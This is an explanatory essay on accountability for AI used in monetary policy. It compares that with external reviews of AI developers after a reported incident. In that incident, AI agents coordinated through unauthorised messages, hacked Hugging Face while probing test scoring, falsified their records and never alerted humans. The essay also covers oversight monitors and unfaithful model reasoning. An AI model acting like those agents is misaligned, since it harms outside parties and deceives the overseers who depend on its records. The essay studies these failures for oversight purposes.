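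No central bank has announced that its committee adopts interest rates recommended by an AI system, but one could easily drift into doing so. Mustacchi (2026), in *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, argues that a system shapes officials' reasoning whenever it influences which risks they consider relevant. The ECB's forest model already does some of this by flagging the quarters in which the official projection looks too low.

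No central bank has an AI system that sets interest rates, and the journalist Leika Kihara judged that few may be ready for one. So far there have only been experiments.

### Simulated rate-setters

In the experiments, several copies of a language model play the members of the FOMC. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024) divided a simulated meeting into five stages. In *FedSight AI* (2025), Hou, Rao and colleagues had their agents read economic indicators and the Federal Reserve's reports on regional conditions, debate the options and vote. The researchers reported 93.75% accuracy for the meetings of 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled decisions.

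The most thorough experiment is *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026). Its twelve agents are copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each given a written profile of a real committee member, including career, past policy leanings and recent speeches. All of them receive the same economic data, news and regional reports. The simulated chair describes the main tension facing the committee without revealing a preferred rate. Members then discuss the economy, the most junior first so that senior members do not sway them, and only in a later round name the rate they favour. The chair proposes a rate, may revise it if enough members object, and calls a vote.

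Over 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate was within a quarter of a point of the real one 94% of the time. The simulation got the direction right (a rise, a cut or no change) in 91% of meetings. The committee changed its rate at only 74 meetings, so always guessing "no change" would have been right 66% of the time. At those 74 meetings, the simulation's average error was 0.13 points, against 0.37 for a forecast of no change and 0.35 for a simple Taylor rule.

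These figures come from a conditional test, which takes some of the circumstances of each meeting as given. Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, an ECB economist who discussed an earlier draft, noted that accuracy was much lower in an unconditional test (Holm-Hadulla (2026), in *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*). The score also measures how closely the models match the FOMC, so a perfect imitation would have kept rates near zero throughout 2021. The experiments are therefore better evidence that language models can imitate a committee than that they could make better decisions.

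### Where a mistake can enter

If a language model had recommended or set a rate that turned out to be too low, at least five things would have contributed to the decision, and different people control them.

| Contributor | Example of a fault | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The forecast assumes that gas prices will level off | Bank staff, statistics offices, markets |
| Training | The training data contain few surges in inflation | The model's developer |
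| Instructions | A prompt describes supply shocks as temporary | Whoever wrote the prompt |
| Surrounding software | A search tool retrieves an out-of-date report | Bank staff or a contractor |
| Human approval | Members adopt the recommendation without testing it | The policy committee |

Training faults are easiest to see in a random forest, which in its ordinary form can only combine outcomes that occur in its training data. Euro area inflation had never been much above 4% before 2021, so a forest trained only on earlier data could not have forecast the 2022 peak, however clear the warning signs. A reviewer can establish this by looking at the data. A language model learns from a vast amount of text, and nobody can point to the passages that led it to treat a price rise as temporary.

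An AI system's instructions can affect its decisions more than they seem to. The profile of Kevin Warsh that Kazinnik and Sinclair used for April 2026 describes him as an inflation hawk but adds that he thinks current conditions warrant rate cuts. If the simulated Warsh then voted for a cut, much of that conclusion came from the profile. In one of their experiments, an economy with high inflation and weak growth, replacing four of the twelve members with historical hawks changed the year-end rate by 1.68 points. The model was the same and only the profiles differed. Changing the committee's formal mandate had a far smaller effect.

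The software around the main model is the least visible source of error. Kazinnik and Sinclair's system uses a smaller model to sort the debating agents' statements, and other AI agents search the web and write reports on each of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts. Their sample report on the Dallas district, from July 2025, leads with figures from March and includes a steel plant in Ascension Parish, in southern Louisiana, which belongs to the Atlanta district. One misplaced plant would hardly change an interest rate, but a reviewer who read only the agents' debate would not have found the error.

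Human approval can fail even without AI, as it did when Australia's old board deferred to its executives. A board that deferred to a model in the same way would be approving its recommendations in name only. Mustacchi argues that oversight works only if people can understand, question and reject a system's output. She wants a central bank to be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it. With those records, a reviewer could at least distinguish a committee that examined bad advice and was persuaded by it from one that never examined it.

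### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that with learning machines the search for a responsible person can fail altogether. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the argument in 2004, long before language models could imitate a committee. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, begins with ordinary objects. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible. If the candle explodes, the maker is. In each case responsibility goes to the person who had control. His argument about machines that learn has this structure:

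1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if he or she had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to act differently.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict or check everything it will do.
3. Its operators often cannot supervise it, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or would cost too much to watch.
4. Society will not give such machines up.
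5. Therefore some harms will occur for which it would be unjust to hold anybody responsible.

One of his examples is a lift system that keeps adjusting to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory.

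The usual reply to the first premise is that control can come earlier. A drunk driver may have no control when he crashes, but he had it when he started drinking. Matthias partly accepts this, since he concedes that a manufacturer could be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. A parliament that let an untested model set interest rates, or officials who kept using it after it began to go wrong, would also be responsible for doing so. But the reply covers only carelessness. If the officials tested the model thoroughly and it still produced a bad rate that nobody could have foreseen, their earlier choice was reasonable.

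The second premise is weaker for a central bank than for the lifts. Matthias's strongest cases are machines that keep learning while they operate, but a central bank can freeze a model, test it on thousands of simulated economies and approve only that version. Matthias argues that test statistics cannot rule out any particular error and so do not settle who is responsible. That seems too strict. Policy committees know from past forecasts how often they miss and by how much, and people reasonably hold them responsible for how they act on a forecast that might be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives a milder version of the argument that survives this objection: the less people can control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it.

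The third and fourth premises fit monetary policy poorly. Committees meet about every six weeks, so they have time to question a model's recommendation, though they could still find it hard to contradict a model that weighs far more data than any official can. Matthias also chose tasks that people cannot do unaided or for which no expert is available, such as diagnosing cancer in a remote area. Countries have people able to sit on a policy committee, so they can refuse to delegate the decision. Refusing would become a disadvantage only if a model had set rates better than people over many years, which nobody has shown.

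This leaves a smaller gap than the one Matthias described. When careful officials use a well-tested model and it fails unforeseeably, nobody deserves blame, but the same is true when a careful human committee is unlucky. The loss of explanation is more serious. An unlucky human committee can still say why it held rates, and reviewers can judge its reasons. An official who replies that the model recommended it has not explained the decision, even if the official did nothing wrong.

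A legislature could still make a named official answer for the model's decisions, as ministers answer for civil servants. Matthias would object to punishing people for what they could not control. That is a reasonable objection to dismissing the official, but it is not unjust to require the official to appear before a committee, disclose the records and explain why the model was in use. The official can only do this well if someone can find out why the model produced that rate.

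### Running the decision again

Reviewers can rerun a model's decision with a different path for gas prices and see whether the decision changes, which they cannot do with the Bank of England committee that met in August 2021. To make this possible, the bank must have saved the exact version of the model, its instructions, the surrounding software and settings, and the data as they stood on the day. Kazinnik and Sinclair already save the economic data for each simulated meeting.

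A language model usually gives somewhat different answers to the same question because the software picks each word partly at random, so reviewers need to run it many times and count the results. In the invented example below, a model left the interest rate unchanged in a country where energy prices were rising. Its data included an assumption that these prices would soon level off, and it had been instructed to look through supply shocks. The reviewers run the saved model 200 times for each row.

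| Energy-price path | Instruction to look through shocks | Runs that raise the rate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, as assumed on the day | Included | 24 | 12% |
| Keeps rising for a year | Included | 142 | 71% |
| Levels off, as assumed on the day | Removed | 96 | 48% |
| Keeps rising for a year | Removed | 170 | 85% |

In the top row, 88% of runs on the original inputs also failed to raise the rate, so the decision was not a fluke. Replacing only the energy path adds 59 percentage points to the share of runs that raise it. With 200 runs per row, chance could explain a difference of about 8 points, so the energy assumption clearly mattered.

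Dividing the blame between the energy assumption and the instruction is harder. Changing the energy path alone adds 59 points and changing the instruction alone adds 36, but changing both adds only 73, so each one's share depends on which is changed first. If reviewers change the energy path first, it accounts for 59 points and the instruction for 14. If they change the instruction first, it accounts for 36 and the energy path for 37. Averaging the two orders gives 48 points to the energy path and 25 to the instruction. The average is a reasonable convention, but reviewers should publish all four rows, because the staff who chose the energy path and the staff who wrote the instruction will each prefer the order that blames them less.

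The verdict also depends on which alternative path for energy prices the reviewers use. Inserting the prices that actually followed shows how the model would have responded with foresight, but does not test its judgement. A path that people considered possible at the time is fairer. Reviewers must also change whatever would have moved with energy prices, such as market interest rates and surveys of expected inflation. Otherwise the model receives figures that could never have occurred together, and its response may be a reaction to that inconsistency.

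Rerunning the AI model only reconstructs the decision. To estimate how much lower inflation would have been under a different decision, reviewers still need an economic model, which depends on the same disputed assumptions about demand and energy prices that affect the estimates for 2021. If a committee had adopted the AI model's advice, reviewers could find out what the AI model would have recommended on other data, but not whether the members would have followed a different recommendation.

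### Look-ahead bias

The saved model also avoids look-ahead bias, because its training ended before the decision. This bias arises when someone tests a model on a past decision and the training data include the outcome. A model trained in 2024 has learned from thousands of articles about the inflation of 2022. If it recommends a rate rise when given the data for August 2021, it may be drawing on those articles.

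A language model's training data may include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. This matters to reviewers who want to use a new model as a benchmark for what a past committee should have seen, and to central banks deciding whether a model is good enough to use. In the Czech National Bank's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB*, staff asked two language models, OpenAI's o1 and xAI's Grok 2, to forecast Czech inflation a year ahead from each quarter between 2019 and late 2024. Both models came out in 2024, so an accurate forecast for 2022 would prove little about their skill.

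In 2025 Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu reported that a language model could reproduce past economic and financial figures very accurately, and that telling it to ignore everything after a given date did not prevent this. Hiding names and dates was also unreliable, because the model could often work them out from context. Three Federal Reserve economists, Leland Crane, Akhil Karra and Paul Soto, found that recall was precise for some recent statistics but worse for older ones. The models tended to mix first official figures with later revisions and to treat some data as published earlier than they were. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, describes their finding as a fuzzy sense of time, with release dates sometimes wrong by several days.

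Blurred recall like this is a problem for a review. Britain's first official estimates of growth after August 2021 were too low on average. A model that had learned the revised figures would seem to have detected the stronger growth, making a committee that had only the early figures look inattentive.

Researchers have several ways to detect lookahead bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking the model about the outcome without supplying any news from the time. Any correct answer must come from training, and if forecasts are better where this recall is stronger, some of their accuracy comes from memory. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses four tests. One compares two models whose training ended at different dates, and another builds an investment portfolio only from returns the model can recall, as a benchmark for its forecasts.

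Kazinnik and Sinclair tested their simulated committee too. When asked directly, GPT-4o could often state what the FOMC had decided. But the simulation's average error was only slightly higher for meetings after the model's training ended in October 2023 (0.091 points) than for earlier ones (0.082). Its largest errors were at well-known emergency meetings whose outcomes the model could recall correctly. Both results are good evidence against the crudest form of the bias, in which the model simply repeats decisions from its training data. However, only about 22 scheduled meetings fall after the cutoff, too few to detect a modest advantage from memory, and none took place in conditions like those of 2021.

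The only complete remedy for lookahead bias is to test a model on events after its training. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* points out that this leaves a short record for any popular model. The problem is worse for monetary policy because inflation surges are rare. Developers can instead train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date, but this is expensive.

### Reasons that may not be the causes

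A language model can produce an explanation for every decision, in as much detail as anyone wants. Hou and colleagues count transparent reasoning among the merits of their simulated committee. A reviewer would have a written reason for every vote, which Australia's reviewers lacked for 2021.

The reason a model gives for a decision may not be what caused it. In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the right answer to test questions. When the models changed their answers to match, their written reasoning usually didn't mention the hints. Other research from 2025 found that written reasoning is a better guide to how a model reached its answer when the task is too hard to complete without it. For an interest-rate decision, a model might need several written steps to weigh the evidence, or it might produce a familiar answer at once and a plausible justification afterwards.

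Policymakers also give reasons that did not influence their decisions, but reviewers can rarely prove it. If an AI model has been saved, reviewers can test its stated reason. Suppose the model's stated reason in the invented example was high unemployment. The reviewers cut the unemployment figure to a very low level and run the model another 200 times. It raises the rate in 14% of runs, compared with 12% at the original figure. That difference is within the range of chance, so unemployment probably did not hold the rate down. Changing the energy path, which was not in the explanation, had shifted the share by 59 points.

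### Models that disappear, and models that everyone uses

These checks depend on the model still being available. Reviews can take years to appear, and a commercial developer may replace or withdraw a model in the meantime. If the bank used the model over the internet, it has no copy of its own. Rerunning the decision on the replacement would bring back look-ahead bias and show only what a different model does. Simpler models have the same problem because staff retrain them as new data arrive. The ECB's forecasts for the first quarter of 2025 had three versions, dated October, November and January, so a reviewer would need to know which one the Governing Council had seen.

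A central bank can avoid most of this by running models on its own computers and archiving every version. The Czech National Bank runs AI on its own servers for sensitive information and uses cloud services for other work. SUERF's *Generative artificial intelligence in central banking* lists robust documentation among its four priorities for central banks. An archive costs little compared with the losses central banks made on their pandemic bond purchases, but it must be set up before anybody knows which decisions will need review.

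A model shared by many central banks would create a different problem. If ten banks asked the same model about the same energy shock, their agreement would be little more evidence than a single forecast, and it would excuse any one bank's error even less than the similar forecasts of 2021 did. Reviewers would also lose their most useful comparison. Bernanke could compare the Bank of England's forecasts with those of other central banks and outside forecasters, which mostly used their own models. If they had all relied on one system, its error would have looked normal, and reviewers would have had to run a different model on the saved data to find it.

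Central banks have not yet converged on the same forecasting models. Michl's April 2026 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology featured quantile regression forests for Czech inflation. The ECB uses the same type of model, but each bank trains its own on its own economy (Michl (2026), in *Governor's Lecture at MIT*). Banks are more likely to converge on the same language models, because few companies can afford to build the best ones.

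The same weakness can arise inside one simulated committee. Holm-Hadulla pointed out that Kazinnik and Sinclair's agents all receive the same information and differ only in their profiles, whereas real policymakers read different sources. Discussion made the agents agree more but did not improve their forecasts. When Kazinnik and Sinclair removed it, dissent rose by about 40%. A unanimous vote by twelve copies of one model would look like a strong consensus in the minutes, but a reviewer would have good reason to count it as a single vote.

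## Independent reviews of AI developers compared with those of central banks

No reviewer has yet had to examine an interest rate set by an AI system. The closest precedent concerns AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by themselves. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. On 26 August OpenAI published its own account, and two outside groups, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, published a joint one.

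Part of a reviewer's work is easier here because the incident was a security failure rather than an economic decision. Reviewers need neither a model of the economy nor a view on how much weight to give unemployment to conclude that agents should not break into another company's servers. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a reviewer could recognise a bad interest rate chosen by a machine. It is more useful for comparing commissioning, scope and access, because OpenAI, like the Bank of England's Court, chose its reviewers and agreed in advance what they would examine.

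### What OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the analysis and restricted the dates they could cover, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators were two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed on with the company on 29 July. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. These resembled questions that METR had proposed a day earlier for any investigation of this kind.

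OpenAI added the seventh question, whether the test itself had contributed. The company had an obvious interest in that question because outsiders had designed the test, but the answer was still useful. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the test's target programs cannot be broken into by the permitted method, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat.

The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether the company's own investigation and remedies were adequate. The outside reviewers could therefore assess the agents but not the company's handling of them. Bernanke's terms of reference were similarly limited, since he could examine the Bank of England's forecasts but not its interest-rate decisions.

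The dates also limited what the investigators could examine. OpenAI set the period from 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator rights on an internal system, to 13 July, the date of the last significant attack on Hugging Face. That period was sensible for a study of the attack, but agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May. An OpenAI team had noticed some of this late that month, and the investigators could not ask what the company did about it. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the American accident board, required by law if companies would not offer it.

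METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. It could afford to work unpaid because, as it reported that month, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in half a year.

### Six days on the premises

OpenAI first planned a single visit of two days. The investigators ended up making three, and their evidence changed greatly between them.

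| Visit | Records of agents' work | Entries from the agents' message board | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | About 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | How the agents reasoned, but not how well they coordinated |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | Who did what, and that some agents had falsified parts of their records |

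After the second visit, checks by the investigators and then by OpenAI suggested that the 285 records, which OpenAI staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, held only about 30% of the relevant activity. If OpenAI had not offered the larger set, the public report would have been based on that selection. OpenAI deserves credit for the offer, which nothing obliged it to make. But the investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, and OpenAI at first preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take too long.

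To test the final set of messages, the investigators drew 100 at random and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. They traced 93 to the exact action and another six to a likely author. Reviewers of a central bank have no comparable check, so they can read every paper a committee received and still not know what share of the important conversations took place elsewhere.

Wijk and colleagues had access to nearly everything, but many of the records ran to millions of words, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. They noticed no instance of it lying to them, but could not rule it out. Economists who review central banks may share the assumptions of the people they judge, but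 here the company under review had made the reviewers' main tool. Using a competitor's model would have meant giving that competitor OpenAI's confidential records.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, whereas the private version had over 100. The investigators state that, apart from the removals they mark, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They also admit that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Central-bank reviewers probably feel a similar pressure, because their profession is small and they may hope for further invitations.

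### What remained for OpenAI to judge

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and none tried to alert a human. The evidence for these findings about conduct is good, but the outside reviewers did not determine why the agents had become inclined to behave this way, since that would have required access to the training.

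Only the company addressed its own part in the failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that a team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access as early as late May, and that the leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp their significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI writes that some signals should have prompted an earlier response "with the benefit of hindsight". The Reserve Bank of New Zealand made the same qualification in 2022, and it raises the same doubt about whether hindsight was needed. No independent reviewer has established what the team's superiors should have known in June if the team knew in May.

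OpenAI did publish facts that embarrass it, and it went further than New Zealand's first self-review in admitting that people inside had the relevant information. However, it named nobody, and it relied on its own estimate of what would have happened with monitoring in place. Its staff calculated that the monitoring system they now use, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these tests. The estimate is probably too favorable, because staff had improved their monitoring using what they learned from the incident. This resembles look-ahead bias, and a fair test would use the monitor as it stood on 7 July.

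OpenAI made changes much faster than any central bank did. It shut down the research model mainly responsible, paused some training, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Staff who receive the most serious alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Some of these measures were expensive, but OpenAI chose them all, and the outsiders had agreed not to assess them. METR's own standard for a full investigation includes asking whether a developer's countermeasures would address the root causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

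Outside pressure came later, when METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September and California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The allegation, which no court has yet tested, concerns whether the breach was part of a pattern, a subject the August agreement excluded. A court can penalise a company and order it to produce documents. The central banks faced nothing similar over the 2021–2023 inflation surge.

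### Evaluators inside the companies

Both the Hugging Face investigation and the reviews of central banks began after the damage. In Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception argued that outsiders also arrive too late if they test only a finished model, because the behaviour behind the breach had developed much earlier. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, promised to place independent evaluators inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. By late November the two companies had announced these arrangements:

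| Evaluator | Host | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Six staff with access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams; no veto on publication |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Tests of models and safeguards | Early stage; Anthropic pays |
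| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist their developers' control | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement-learning run, and the monitoring system | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own behaviour tests | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some publication |

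METR's agreement with Anthropic gives an outside reviewer more freedom than any of the others. Anthropic's reason for it, given in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, since some information would help malicious users or competitors. METR cannot see customer data, legal advice or the design of the models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic can require removals from METR's reports only in narrow categories, and METR can complain publicly about a removal without revealing the content. Earlier that week Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, so these terms probably resulted from hard bargaining.

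Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported that Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. The difference is large, because a bank examiner works for an authority, often a central bank, that can order the bank to change what it does, whereas METR can only publish and is there at Anthropic's invitation.

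The choice of Accenture, a consulting firm, is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The two already ran a joint business group, and evaluators have argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory they do other significant business with (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). Under Anthropic's own October criteria, an evaluator should not depend on the company financially. Accenture is big enough to survive losing one client, but readers have to take more on trust in its findings than in METR's.

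OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research's staff cannot publish what they learn in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, although they can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm it. Under this rule, the reviewers of Australia's central bank could have reported that senior staff advised dropping the yield target in mid-2021 only if the bank had formally confirmed it or they had found other proof. However, OpenAI cannot demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly what its staff could not examine.

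Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told American public radio that the assessors' scope was very narrow. Only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz 2026) welcomes the four choices because nobody had forced OpenAI to admit anyone, but says the terms fall well short of what Altman had promised. This seems right, because assessors who could speak only to approved staff would not have the access an employee has.

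Central banks have never gone this far with their monetary policy. Even Bernanke sat in on only one forecast round. An outsider who sat in on every round would hear the arguments that minutes leave out, and could be allowed to publish after a delay. Market-sensitive information is an obstacle, but New Zealand's Treasury already has an observer at the central bank's policy meetings.

### Audits that a company cannot decline

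The arrangements inside the companies are all voluntary, as is the White House accord of 29 September, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. An auditor normally checks conduct against a standard that someone else wrote, while an evaluator may investigate whatever it and the developer agree on. Since the companies say that no standards exist for access or reporting, a company can meet the pledge on terms it has negotiated. When OpenAI describes its four assessments as fulfilling a commitment, it cites the accord rather than Altman's earlier promise.

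State law could remove some of AI companies' discretion over external reviews. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. A yearly requirement covers quiet years as well as disasters, as Sweden's parliamentary evaluations do, and a company cannot wait until it has good results to report. It would also reduce the pressure that METR's investigators described, because auditors need not fear that a harsh report will lead companies to stop having audits, though companies could still switch to a more lenient auditor if they are allowed to choose. California's register of AI auditors could help outsiders see who offers audits, but it doesn't give anyone access to a company's records. Such details matter a great deal. New Zealand's law, for example, requires regular reviews but lets the central bank write them.

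### Withdrawing a model

A government that wants to replace a central banker usually has to wait for a term to end. OpenAI, by contrast, deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible for the breach within weeks. A model has no fixed term and no reputation to protect from unfair dismissal, and removing it does not threaten anyone's independence. A central bank that relied on a model to set interest rates could drop it between two meetings.

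This is a weaker sanction than it seems, because the developer is the institution that did badly. OpenAI never intended to sell this model, so it lost a research tool rather than a product. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, remained on sale. The penalties that might influence the company's next decision are the delays to its training and any that a court imposes.

The developer that withdraws a model also trains its successor. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing its systems had become more frequent during a training run that contributed to the withdrawn model, and that training had then reinforced them. A new model trained in the same way could acquire the same habit. The withdrawn model may also have helped to shape later ones, for instance by generating training data, and that question too was outside the investigators' scope. Central banks have a milder version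 of this problem. Australia replaced Philip Lowe with his deputy, but she could choose not to repeat his promises.

Unlike a treasurer, an AI developer can try to train the fault out. OpenAI says it now rewards models for stopping when a task is broken and trains them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. METR's assessment of the company's largest training run may give the first independent evidence of whether this works. Reviewers should focus more on the training process than on the model that failed, much as the reviewers of Australia's central bank focused more on how the board worked than on who sat on it.

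Withdrawing a model can also obstruct a review. Wijk and colleagues could not question the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. The investigators might have run the model again under changed conditions, but instead they had to infer its motives from records, some of which agents had altered. OpenAI encrypted the model and did not say it had deleted it, so a later investigator could still rerun it in a secure setting. A central bank that dropped a faulty model would also need to keep a copy so that reviewers could rerun it.

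### How soon a review has to come

The outside report on Hugging Face appeared 44 days after the last attack. The central-bank reviews took between 11 and 57 months, counted from December 2021. Working quickly left some conclusions unsettled in both cases. Australia's reviewers put off a firm verdict on the surge, and METR and Redwood call their answers preliminary. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower one first. New Zealand did something similar unintentionally, with four years between its two reviews.

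How soon a review is needed depends on how quickly the harm develops. The attack on Hugging Face took about three days, and OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after it had ended. No review could have been done in time to stop it. The behaviour behind the attack took much longer to develop. Agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May, and a team saw the warning signs about six weeks before the breach. METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing their terms, so an equally fast investigation begun in late May would have finished before the tests that led to the breach started. But somebody would have had to recognise the signs as serious, and the investigation would have had to cover training.

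An AI system that set interest rates would fall between these extremes. Its mistakes would take a year or two to appear in prices, but committees meet about every six weeks, so a four-week examination would fit between two decisions. Not knowing how inflation would turn out would help the examiners in one respect, because they would have to judge the system on the evidence it had, as the definition of a policy error requires. They could also rerun the saved decision while the model was still in use. Reviewers four years later would know the result, but by then the same system or its successors would have made about thirty more decisions.

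For a system that traded bonds minute by minute on a central bank's behalf, even four weeks would be too long. Its operators would need automatic monitoring and someone with the authority to stop it, and outside reviewers would do more good by testing those safeguards in advance than by explaining a loss afterwards. METR is preparing such a test of OpenAI's monitoring. It would learn little from the monitor's record on the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI has already studied closely, so it will have to look for misbehaviour that OpenAI has not seen before.
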